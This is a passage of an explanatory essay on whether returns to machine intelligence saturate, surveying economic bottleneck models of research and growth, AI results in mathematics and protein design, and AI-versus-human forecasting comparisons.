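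Other researchers often use somewhat weaker bottlenecks. Tadepalli's (2026) model of AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a value equivalent to θ of about −0.64. At that value, machines would need to take over 39 per cent of human tasks for a tenfold speed-up. The models of AI-driven growth that Tadepalli reviews use values from −1 to about −0.5, so Jones's usual choice is at the pessimistic end of their range. Those models draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across whole economies, which are also far from direct evidence about AI in research.

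For AI research itself, Tadepalli allows θ to be anywhere from minus infinity to about −0.2. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate how well computing replaces researchers in this field, and they call it inconclusive. They add that the right formula depends on "the returns to intelligence", which they say researchers understand poorly. Jones's model can show what follows from a given θ, but the evidence needed to determine θ does not yet exist.

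### Smarter AI also does more tasks

Jones treats machine productivity and the share of tasks that machines do as separate quantities, and concludes that increasing the share matters more than making machines brilliant at a few tasks. But smarter AI would also increase the share, by taking over some of the many tasks that people do today only because AI is not yet good enough at them.

Jones describes this possibility in another footnote. Machines may in some sense exist for every task but work too poorly or cost too much to use for many of them. Machine productivity would then determine the share of tasks that are automated, because every improvement would make machines worth using for more tasks.

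Research can speed up much more if machines also take over tasks that people do now. In the earlier laboratory example, people do half of the tasks at a cost of 1 per unit. In this version, a machine could do half of those human tasks at a cost of 5, but no machine can do the rest. If all machines become ten times as productive, the cost of 5 falls to 0.5 and machines take over those tasks. Research becomes 2.2 times as fast, compared with 1.68 times if machines did only their old tasks. A hundredfold improvement makes research 5.1 times as fast, compared with 2.04 times.

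In this example, machines' share of spending also rises from 33 to 51 per cent after the tenfold improvement, then falls to 24 per cent after the hundredfold one. The share equals the elasticity, so the marginal return to intelligence also rises before it falls. Jones's result that it falls steadily holds only while machines do the same set of tasks. His figure of one third for a very small improvement depends less on this assumption, because when machines have only just become worth using for a task, it costs about the same with or without them.

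Whether a smarter model could automate a task depends on why people still do it. A smarter model could take over data analysis that today's models get wrong too often, but it would still need a suitable robot to handle mice.

Tadepalli models the connection by letting a single level of technology determine both how many research tasks AI can do and how much work it does with a given amount of computing. The model also holds the number of researchers fixed, while Jones lets a laboratory hire as many as it can afford at the current wage. Jones's assumption is reasonable for one laboratory, but the world cannot quickly double its supply of scientists. The ceiling still responds to automation in the same way in both models. At θ = −1, halving the share of tasks that only people can do quadruples the ceiling.

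Tadepalli finds that making AI more productive can't replace expanding the range of tasks it can do, or vice versa. If AI became far more productive but still couldn't do some tasks, the people doing those tasks would hold research back. If it could do more tasks but got no more work out of each chip, the same computing power would be spread over more tasks, leaving less for each.

Tadepalli uses the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate to estimate how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The length AI can handle has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in the same test, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. At that pace, the share of work that only people can do would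 shrink by about 92 per cent a year.

Figures from inside an AI company suggest a slower change. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. People's share therefore fell by about a quarter in five months, while Tadepalli's rate would have cut it by about 65 per cent. Tadepalli estimates what AI could do half of the time, whereas Anthropic counts work that AI did. But a company can hand over work only when AI does it reliably enough, so Anthropic's figure is probably closer to what Jones means by automation. With Jones's usual starting values and θ = −1, cutting people's share by a quarter would raise the ceiling from 2.25 times to 4.

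Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argue that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent a dramatic acceleration if automation advances quickly enough. They rely on a theoretical model and say they lack data on which tasks will stay difficult and how much those would slow progress. Their argument is compatible with Jones's ceilings, which depend on the share of tasks still left to humans and rise whenever that share falls.

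The share of research tasks that people do may not fall as fast as machines take over existing work, because research can acquire new tasks. The economist Bronwyn Hall raises this possibility in her published comment on the paper (Hall 2025). By Jones's account, she describes how computing transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still perform a large share of the important research tasks there. Jones accepts that new tools can create new human tasks, although his calculations use a fixed list. If machines took over 90 per cent of today's human tasks but research came to need new human work equal to 15 per cent of today's, the ceiling at θ = −1 would be 36 times today's rate instead of 225.

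## What does more machine intelligence add to the whole economy?

Research is a small part of an economy, and much of the rest consists of making, moving and looking after things. Kording and Marinescu ask what happens to output and wages if AI can do all the thinking in an economy but physical work remains. Their model has an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, such as accounting or programming. It also has a physical sector, which covers manual work and any skilled work that someone must do in person, such as surgery or classroom teaching.

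Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital, and AI is the capital of the intelligence sector. Workers can move freely between the two sectors. The CES function combines physical output, P, and intelligence, I, into the output of the whole economy, Y.

### Why output reaches a ceiling

The marginal product of AI capital, K, is the output gained from more intelligence times the intelligence gained from more AI capital:

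dY/dK = (∂Y/∂I) · (∂I/∂K)

Returns can diminish in either term, but with different consequences.

Once AI performs every intelligence task, Kording and Marinescu set intelligence, I, equal to K^0.94, where K is AI capital. They take the exponent from a study of how professional services firms grow. Doubling AI capital then raises intelligence by 92 per cent. An exponent below 1 lowers the return to AI capital a little, but it cannot create a ceiling because intelligence still grows without limit.

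The ceiling comes from ∂Y/∂I. In the baseline, output is

Y = (0.2·P^θ + 0.8·I^θ)^(1/θ), with θ = −0.67

When θ is negative, I^θ shrinks towards zero as I grows, and output approaches a fixed multiple of P, here about 11. When θ is positive, both I^θ and output grow without limit. The table applies the baseline values to an economy where AI already does all the intelligence tasks and the physical sector stays the same size.

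| AI capital | Output if the sectors are complements (θ = −0.67) | Output if they are substitutes (θ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.37 | 1.77 |
| 32 times | 2.65 | 19 |
| 1,024 times | 3.12 | 425 |
| Without limit | at most 3.19 | no limit |

When inputs are complements, one per cent more AI capital initially raises output by 0.51 per cent. After AI capital has doubled ten times, a further one per cent raises output by only 0.014 per cent, although it still raises intelligence by 0.94 per cent.

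Kording and Marinescu hold the physical sector fixed because AI changes so much faster. By their figures, the price of having AI do a given task was halving about every six months, while the price of an industrial robot halved roughly every 13 years between 1995 and 2025. But the physical sector does grow, and if its output grew by 2 per cent a year, the ceiling would rise by 2 per cent a year too. Growth that saturates in this model therefore slows to the pace of the physical sector but need not stop.

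### Why wages can rise and then fall

Kording and Marinescu distinguish automation, in which AI takes over tasks from people, from adding more AI to tasks it already does. Automation raises output, which makes workers more valuable. It also pushes them into the physical sector, where more people have to share the same machines and buildings. In the baseline, the combined effect is approximately

% change in wages = 1.67 × (% change in output − % change in the physical sector's share of workers)

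Suppose a round of automation raises output by 3 per cent. If the physical sector's share of workers grows by 1 per cent, from 30 to 30.3 per cent, wages rise by about 3.3 per cent. If that share grows by 5 per cent, to 31.5 per cent, wages fall by about 3.3 per cent. With a fixed stock of AI, the early rounds of automation resemble the first case and the last rounds resemble the second, so wages rise and then fall.

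The fall in wages depends on values that Kording and Marinescu chose to illustrate a rise followed by a fall. They had no good data on the weight of the physical sector in total output or the weight of capital within that sector. If they raise the physical sector's weight from 0.2 to 0.35, wages rise throughout.

The result also changes if the stock of AI grows during automation. If AI takes five years to take over all intelligence tasks and AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise steadily and then level off. If AI capital doubles every two years instead, wages rise more slowly but never fall. With the same two-year doubling, wages do fall for a time if the two sectors are substitutes, because the economy then depends less on the physical work that displaced workers have moved into. After full automation, though, wages can grow without limit. Easier substitution is better for output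 but can be worse for wages during the transition.

In the model, automation can lower wages only if the physical sector's share of workers is growing, a condition that is easy to test. Kording and Marinescu cite 2025 evidence that this share was stable or falling, which would mean that automation was still raising wages then.

### A borrowed elasticity

The ceiling depends mostly on θ, which Kording and Marinescu acknowledge nobody has measured directly. They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 (θ = −0.67), the middle of a range that other economists estimated for capital and labour in American manufacturing. They reason that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence.

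The comparison is loose because a welder is labour but does physical work, and design software is capital but does intellectual work. By Kording and Marinescu's definitions, most factory workers belong to the physical sector. The manufacturing estimate is therefore better evidence of how machines replace workers within that sector, and they also use it that way. It is weak evidence of how well a better plan or design can make up for a shortage of manual workers.

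They also try values of θ from −1 to −0.1. With their other settings unchanged, unlimited AI would raise output 1.6 times at θ = −1 and more than two million times at θ = −0.1.

### Weak links and the growth of the past

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Chad Jones (not Benjamin Jones) and Christopher Tonetti draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of manufacturing data. They divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them for the tasks machines already do and also give them new tasks. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour include both responses, so Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than those estimates. They use 0.3, equivalent to θ = −2.33. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links".

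This choice has a large effect on the value of AI. If unlimited AI took over tasks that make up a share s of the economy and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output would rise by about 19 per cent at σ = 0.3, 84 per cent at Kording and Marinescu's 0.6, and 238 per cent at 0.75.

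If nothing else changes, as assumed here, the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally productive there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 per cent instead of 19.

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much automation contributed in the past. They find that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken on new tasks, the sector's productivity growth (growth in output beyond what extra workers and capital explain) would have been 87 per cent lower. This supports Benjamin Jones's finding that giving machines more kinds of tasks matters more than making them better at a few.

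The figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In February 2026, they put automation's share of past growth at around half, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk about an earlier version of the paper.

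### From 2.5 per cent growth to an explosion

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which produces better machines and further automation. They run the model with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend.

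In the other case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches almost 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model breaks down. The paper describes its numbers as preliminary, and those for the fast case have already risen. In Chad Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), slides for a talk in May, growth reaches 13 per cent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a later talk, gives 2040 as the year it does so.

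Whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

Φ·n/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. In the historical case, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1 per cent, so growth would eventually reach 19 per cent a year. The economy approaches that rate so slowly that the difference is hard to see this century. With a Φ of 0.9, the eventual rate would be 9 per cent. A small error in Φ therefore changes the distant future completely while barely affecting the next few decades.

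Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for Φ:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1−σ))/3

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, the historical pace of 1.7 per cent gives a Φ of about 1, and the computer industry's 4 per cent gives about 2. If σ were 0.6 instead, the historical pace alone would give about 1.6. Both the elasticity and the speed of automation can turn slow growth into an explosion.

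### How GATE allows faster growth

Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), can produce much faster growth than Kording and Marinescu's, though its bottlenecks are almost identical (its default θ is −0.65, compared with their −0.67). In GATE, society invests in chips and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks. The additional output then pays for more investment in AI and ordinary capital.

The largest difference is that AI can eventually take over every task. Suppose people do all the tasks at first, displaced workers stay idle and ordinary capital does not grow. With the default settings, unlimited AI would double output if it could do half of the tasks, raise it tenfold if it could do 90 per cent and a hundredfold if it could do 99 per cent. Bottlenecks remain strong throughout, but this limit on output disappears once AI does every task. After that, doubling both AI labour and ordinary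 capital doubles output.

Kording and Marinescu rule this out by assuming that cheap machines can't do physical tasks and by holding physical capital fixed in their main simulations. They concede that robots could take over some physical tasks, and that the "physical sector" would then be whatever work people still did. Jones and Tonetti let ordinary capital grow, and they consider cases with and without tasks that machines can never do. In their historical case, whether such tasks exist makes no visible difference for 75 years, because machines take so long to reach the last tasks. The pace of automation therefore matters most over the coming decades, and whether some tasks always need people matters more later.

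The pace of change in GATE depends on how much computing it would take to train AI that can do everything. The default is about 60 billion times as much as the largest training run at the start of 2025, after allowing for better algorithms. Epoch AI puts the requirement between 10^33 and 10^41 operations, so the model is better suited to comparing assumptions than to predicting a date. Several default settings also favour fast growth, such as that workers change tasks instantly, investors know how automation will unfold, and shortages of land or natural resources never limit output. On the other hand, GATE leaves out any effect of AI on research outside AI.

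### Can the past tell us how strong the bottlenecks will be?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) objects to Jones and Tonetti's assumption that each new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey argues that people would instead aim innovation at the bottlenecks, where they could make the most money. If electricians were holding back the whole economy, for example, a robot that could rewire a house would be extremely valuable.

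This is a plausible reason to expect faster growth, but companies have always profited from removing bottlenecks, so the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. Coey's objection would change the forecast much only if AI made those efforts more successful or their rewards much larger.

He also doubts that numbers estimated from past decades will still hold. AI might help scientists combine earlier findings or choose better experiments, which would change the relationship between research and new ideas. Jones and Tonetti assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research. If AI reduced that multiple to four, Φ in their historical case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Coey has only anecdotes to suggest that AI is having such an effect, and he admits that proposing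 changes to a model is much easier than building a better one.

Bayesian Investor thinks general-purpose robots will match typical human workers by about 2030, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. With such robots, the elasticity would matter much less, because the remaining bottlenecks would mostly be things like energy, which investment can expand. The forecast relies heavily on extending AI's rapid progress in cognitive tasks to physical ones. Jones and Tonetti think that for several decades people will still do some physical and personal work, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

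### What the productivity figures can tell us

Computers provide the longest record. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Chad Jones's estimate that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed near 2 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of income going to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, even as computing power soared. This happens with complements because when one input becomes abundant, its price falls faster than its quantity rises.

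This is good evidence that more computing power alone does not cause explosive growth. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most of those computers could not take over a new task until someone wrote a program for it. Chad Jones also suggests that computers and other great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case they contributed more than the steady 2 per cent implies.

For AI itself, Kording and Marinescu rely on studies of early chatbots. In Denmark, workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time. In an American survey from late 2024, users reported saving 5.4 per cent of their time, which averages to 1.4 per cent across all workers. Trials in particular jobs found productivity gains of 15 to 56 per cent. Kording and Marinescu regard the small economy-wide savings as consistent with saturation.

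These results are now dated. The chatbots mostly answered questions and drafted text, whereas by August 2026 AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Even at the time, a small saving was poor evidence of saturation, because a single measurement of a weak tool cannot show whether the gain shrinks as AI improves and other inputs stay the same. Kording and Marinescu also cite a report that only 5 per cent of firms had successfully introduced custom AI tools, but this is more likely a sign that the tools were hard to adopt.

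More recent aggregate figures do not show explosive growth either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That figure covers every cause of productivity growth, so AI's contribution could be larger or smaller. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) attributes about half of American labour productivity growth to making and using software, which includes much of AI but also many other things.

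We would expect slow growth if the returns to intelligence had saturated, but also if firms had yet to adopt AI properly. Suppose that every firm uses AI well but gains only 2 per cent because physical work limits the benefit. Output rises by 2 per cent, and better AI would add little. Suppose instead that a tenth of the economy has reorganised around AI and gained 20 per cent, while the rest has gained nothing. Output again rises by 2 per cent, but if the rest reorganised and gained as much, it could rise by another 18 per cent of its original level without any improvement in AI.

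Bontadini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their estimates, which are consistent with both weak links and too little investment in reorganising firms. They propose tracking the price of AI and the share of income that goes to it. As the price falls, AI's share should rise if AI and labour are substitutes and fall if they are complements. But the share can stay low for years while firms retrain staff and redesign their work, and national accounts barely measure that investment. Firms also increasingly rent AI through the cloud, so statisticians often record it as a running cost instead of capital.

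Data on individual firms could help show whether slow adoption or saturation is limiting economy-wide gains. If firms that reorganised early keep gaining as models improve, slow adoption is probably the cause. If their gains level off while models continue to improve, saturation becomes more likely, at least until those firms can expand their physical inputs.

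## On which tasks does being smarter help most?

Jones expected pure mathematics to gain more from intelligence than experimental fields would. The results AI produced in mathematics, biology and political forecasting in 2026 allow a rough test of that expectation.

### Three results in mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow that obeys them always stays smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that it does not. The company's AI agents constructed a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up so much that its velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. The fluid starts at rest, is pushed by a smooth force, and always has finite energy.

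A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nearly 100 agents had already settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, in about 50 hours.

The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, concerns polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. It says that if the formulas pass a certain test, other polynomials can always recover the original list. By July 2026, mathematicians had used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample, a set of formulas that passes the test but turns two different lists into the same one. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is very quick to verify but that brute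 force would be very unlikely to find it.

### Smarter models or more copies?

Because a computer can check a proof, one success among thousands of failures is enough. If each of N independent agents has a probability p of solving a problem, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1−p)^N

If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 10,000 agents will succeed. If a smarter model raises each agent's chance to 1 in 100, 100 agents give about the same result. More copies can therefore make up for a weaker model, but only if each copy has some chance of success.

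OpenAI changed both the model and the number of agents. It used a new internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to a further trained version during the work. It reports no attempt at Navier–Stokes with 10,000 copies of the older model or with only 100 copies of the new one, so nobody can say precisely how much each change contributed.

The Euler result is the best evidence that the smarter model mattered, because it took only about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1 per cent of the 880,000 that 10,000 agents could have worked in 88 hours. Models also seem to have improved a great deal over the summer. In June, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best AI solved 6 of 10 unseen research problems and fell short of top mathematicians. That test used different problems and probably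 much less computing, so it is only a rough baseline.

The number of agents probably mattered more for Navier–Stokes. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI passed useful ideas from one group to another, so the agents could build on each other's work. They also started from the Euler result.

OpenAI's researchers also contributed by choosing the problems and moving agents to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising. They began after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. OpenAI later connected the rumours to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work, but it cannot rule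 out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Mathematics also has a physical input, computing. OpenAI executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text the agents generated on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for 43 per cent of that text, or about $6.5 million.

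### Designing a protein and testing it

Computers cannot yet reliably check whether a new protein will work, so someone has to make it and test it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes designs that its models produced by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected candidates. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), reports that the protein company Onava tested 322 designs and that 35 of them (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets.

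The results varied by target. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 successes for the immune protein IL-17A and only one for the nerve-growth receptor TrkA. If each target received an equal share of the designs, the success rates were about 28 and 1.6 per cent. By the formula above, a laboratory would need to test about 10 designs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success with IL-17A, and about 190 with TrkA. A smarter designer could therefore save far more tests on the harder target. The time saved would be less than the number of tests suggests, because a laboratory can test many designs at once, and a round of 10 takes about as long as a round of 190.

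Smarter models did better on computer tests of protein design. oaoage reports that the score for ranking mutations by their effect on stability rose from 0.41 with GPT-5.6 to 0.57 with GPT-6.2. An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7 per cent of its designs when building a protein around a given structural feature, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion, a specialised model, and slightly less for GPT-6.2. But GPT-6.2 designed all the small proteins that Onava tested, so the experiment does not show how many more would have bound if a smarter model had designed them. 凤凰网 compares the 10.9 per cent binding rate with the 19 per cent that RFdiffusion's developers reported, though a difference in targets could explain much of the gap.

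Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug. Researchers have to find out whether the protein binds to anything else, remains stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. Human trials usually begin by testing safety in a small group and end with a comparison in hundreds or thousands of patients.

Suppose design and early laboratory work take 2 years and the regulatory pipeline takes 7.5 years, in line with Amodei's figure. Eliminating the first stage would cut the total from 9.5 years to 7.5, making development only 1.27 times as fast.

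Better decisions about which drugs to test could be worth more. Historically, about one in ten drugs that entered human trials was approved, and many of the others failed because acting on the chosen target did not help patients enough. If AI raised the success rate to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even though each drug took just as long to develop. The return to intelligence would then look high if measured by the number of drugs approved each year, but low if measured by the time taken to develop each one.

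### Is it thinking or checking that makes mathematics fast?

These results broadly support Jones's expectation. AI solved a famous mathematical problem within days, while a promising protein still needs years of tests. However, there is no common unit for comparing a proof with a success rate of 10.9 per cent. OpenAI also tried all the open Millennium Prize problems in September and announced a solution to only one, so returns varied a great deal even within mathematics.

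Progress in mathematics may be fast as much because work can be checked quickly as because it needs no experiments. An agent can find an error in a proof and try again within minutes, and developers can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Historians and company strategists also work mostly by thinking, but they may wait years to find out whether a judgment was right, or never find out.

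Political forecasting is a useful test because it needs no laboratory but the answers still arrive slowly. Some researchers think good human forecasters are already close to the best possible. If so, more intelligence would add little, even with unlimited computing and data.

### Chollet's upper bound

Chollet's conjecture that intelligence has an upper bound depends on his definition of it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Intelligence in this sense is a conversion ratio from experience to skill.

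A guessing game shows how such a ratio can have a limit. One player picks a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000, and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so a player who always halves them needs at most 20 questions, and no strategy can guarantee success in fewer. A player who needs 25 can therefore improve only until they need 20.

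Chollet accepts that even very smart people are not quite at the bound. He also expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but thinks people can mostly get these from tools. He doesn't measure how close people are to the bound, which matters because if an ideal scientist could learn from 10 experiments what the best human scientists learn from 100, a smarter AI could still help some experimental fields progress about ten times faster.

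The mathematical results do not settle the question. Mathematicians have had computers for decades without solving Navier–Stokes, so ordinary tools were not enough. But 880,000 agent-hours equals about 440 years of full-time work by one person, and the agents probably worked faster than people do. Chollet could attribute the proof to that effort instead of to greater intelligence.

Chess shows that the best people at a task can fall well short of what is possible. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, notes that when computers first overtook the world champion, they would have lost if they had started a pawn down. They can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. Much of this improvement came from examining more positions, which Chollet might again count as speed.

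### Error that no forecaster can remove

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many real-world tasks have high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in what people are trying to predict, and that human performance is already close to the limit this error sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

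Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the best probability anyone could draw from the available evidence is q, a forecaster who says p has an expected score of

q·(1−q) + (p−q)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which is 0.21 if q is 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.6 can expect a score of 0.22, so perfect reasoning would improve the score by only 0.01. But q depends on the evidence. A good private poll might raise it to 0.9, which would reduce the irreducible error to 0.09.

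Chaos helps make some errors hard to remove. When errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings make an error about a thousand times larger. Intelligence can improve the forecast's equations or where instruments are placed, but once the equations are right, every extra day has to come from better measurements.

Some features of a chaotic system are still predictable. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but they can say that July will be warmer than January. The weather is evidence that limits on prediction can exist, but we can't infer from it how close political forecasters are to theirs, because nobody has measured a doubling time for errors in election forecasts.

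The Astral Codex Ten essay gives a rough idea of how much forecasting error is left. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, giving every event a 50 per cent chance always produces an error score of 0.25. Professional forecasters score about 0.13 lower, at about 0.12. Nobody knows how much of that remaining error is irreducible.

The essay estimates the room for improvement by analogy with past advances in forecasting and chess. If a prediction market, where people bet on future events, gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that will in fact happen, the essay's guess is that the best possible AI would on average give it between 54 and 62 per cent. Even 54 per cent would be more useful than it sounds. A well-calibrated forecaster could average 54 per cent on the events that happen by giving 64 per cent to half of the events the market puts at 50 per cent and 36 per cent to the other half.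 Betting at the market price on the events given 64 per cent would earn an average profit of 28 per cent.

### Has AI reached the limit of forecasting?

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison between AI and people, because ten professionals and the ten best bots answer the same questions at the same time. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question in each season.

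| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last two seasons is too small to distinguish from chance, but four of the ten professionals each beat every bot in the summer. Adding more bots to a team did not help (all 274 together scored −12.08), because nobody can check forecasts in advance and keep only the right ones, as mathematicians can with proofs.

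Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with them. One, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets.

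The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that forecasters receive the current market price with each market question, and that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, reliably beat that price. A system could therefore do well on these questions largely by copying the price.

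Some forecasters think AI has already moved ahead of people. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but he considers it an open question whether AI can make good conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, on 20 August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people.

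Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI did as well as trained people and no better in the newest direct comparison. But the results do not yet support their explanation, which is that people are close to the limit. If it is right, the bots' scores should level off near 0 instead of passing 0 and continuing to rise. Two seasons near 0 are too few to tell which will happen.

### What would count against a ceiling?

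The clearest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be a lasting AI lead over a team of trained people with the same information and simple tools. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.6 points on either side of the bots' score, so a lead of 4 points in a similar season would be hard to attribute to luck. Four such seasons together could reveal a lead of about 2 points. Metaculus asks about many subjects, so the political questions would need a separate comparison. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) could help because it publishes experts' and AI systems' probabilities for the same political events before the outcomes are known.

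Someone also has to decide beforehand how large a lead would be meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. Without an agreed threshold, their supporters could dismiss almost any AI lead as the result of those weaknesses.

Testing Chollet's bound requires a different experiment, in which people and successive AI models learn an unfamiliar task with the same number of examples and the same tools. There would have to be so few examples that speed and memory gave little advantage. If each new model needed half as many examples as the last, long after models had overtaken the best people, human intelligence could not be close to the bound. If the number stopped falling near the human level while models kept improving at other things, Chollet's conjecture would look much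 stronger.

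## Can more intelligence remove the limits on its own usefulness?

In the formula for bottlenecks, output reaches a ceiling because physical input stays fixed while intelligence grows. A sufficiently capable AI might raise that ceiling by designing better robots and laboratories or by finding ways to need fewer of them. Amodei agrees that this will happen over time. But in footnote 10 of *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that AI that builds better AI will probably have a smaller effect than readers might expect, because of "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but also expects other factors to eventually limit what the extra intelligence achieves.

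### Working around the bottlenecks

Some readers of the essay thought Amodei accepted these limits too readily. One doubted that anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable, since AI could put far more intellectual labour into a problem than humanity has put into any subject. Another cited Amodei's own claim that the great discoveries in biology matter because they help overcome complexity and missing data. This reader argued that if intelligence can produce such tools for biologists, it can presumably produce them in other fields too.

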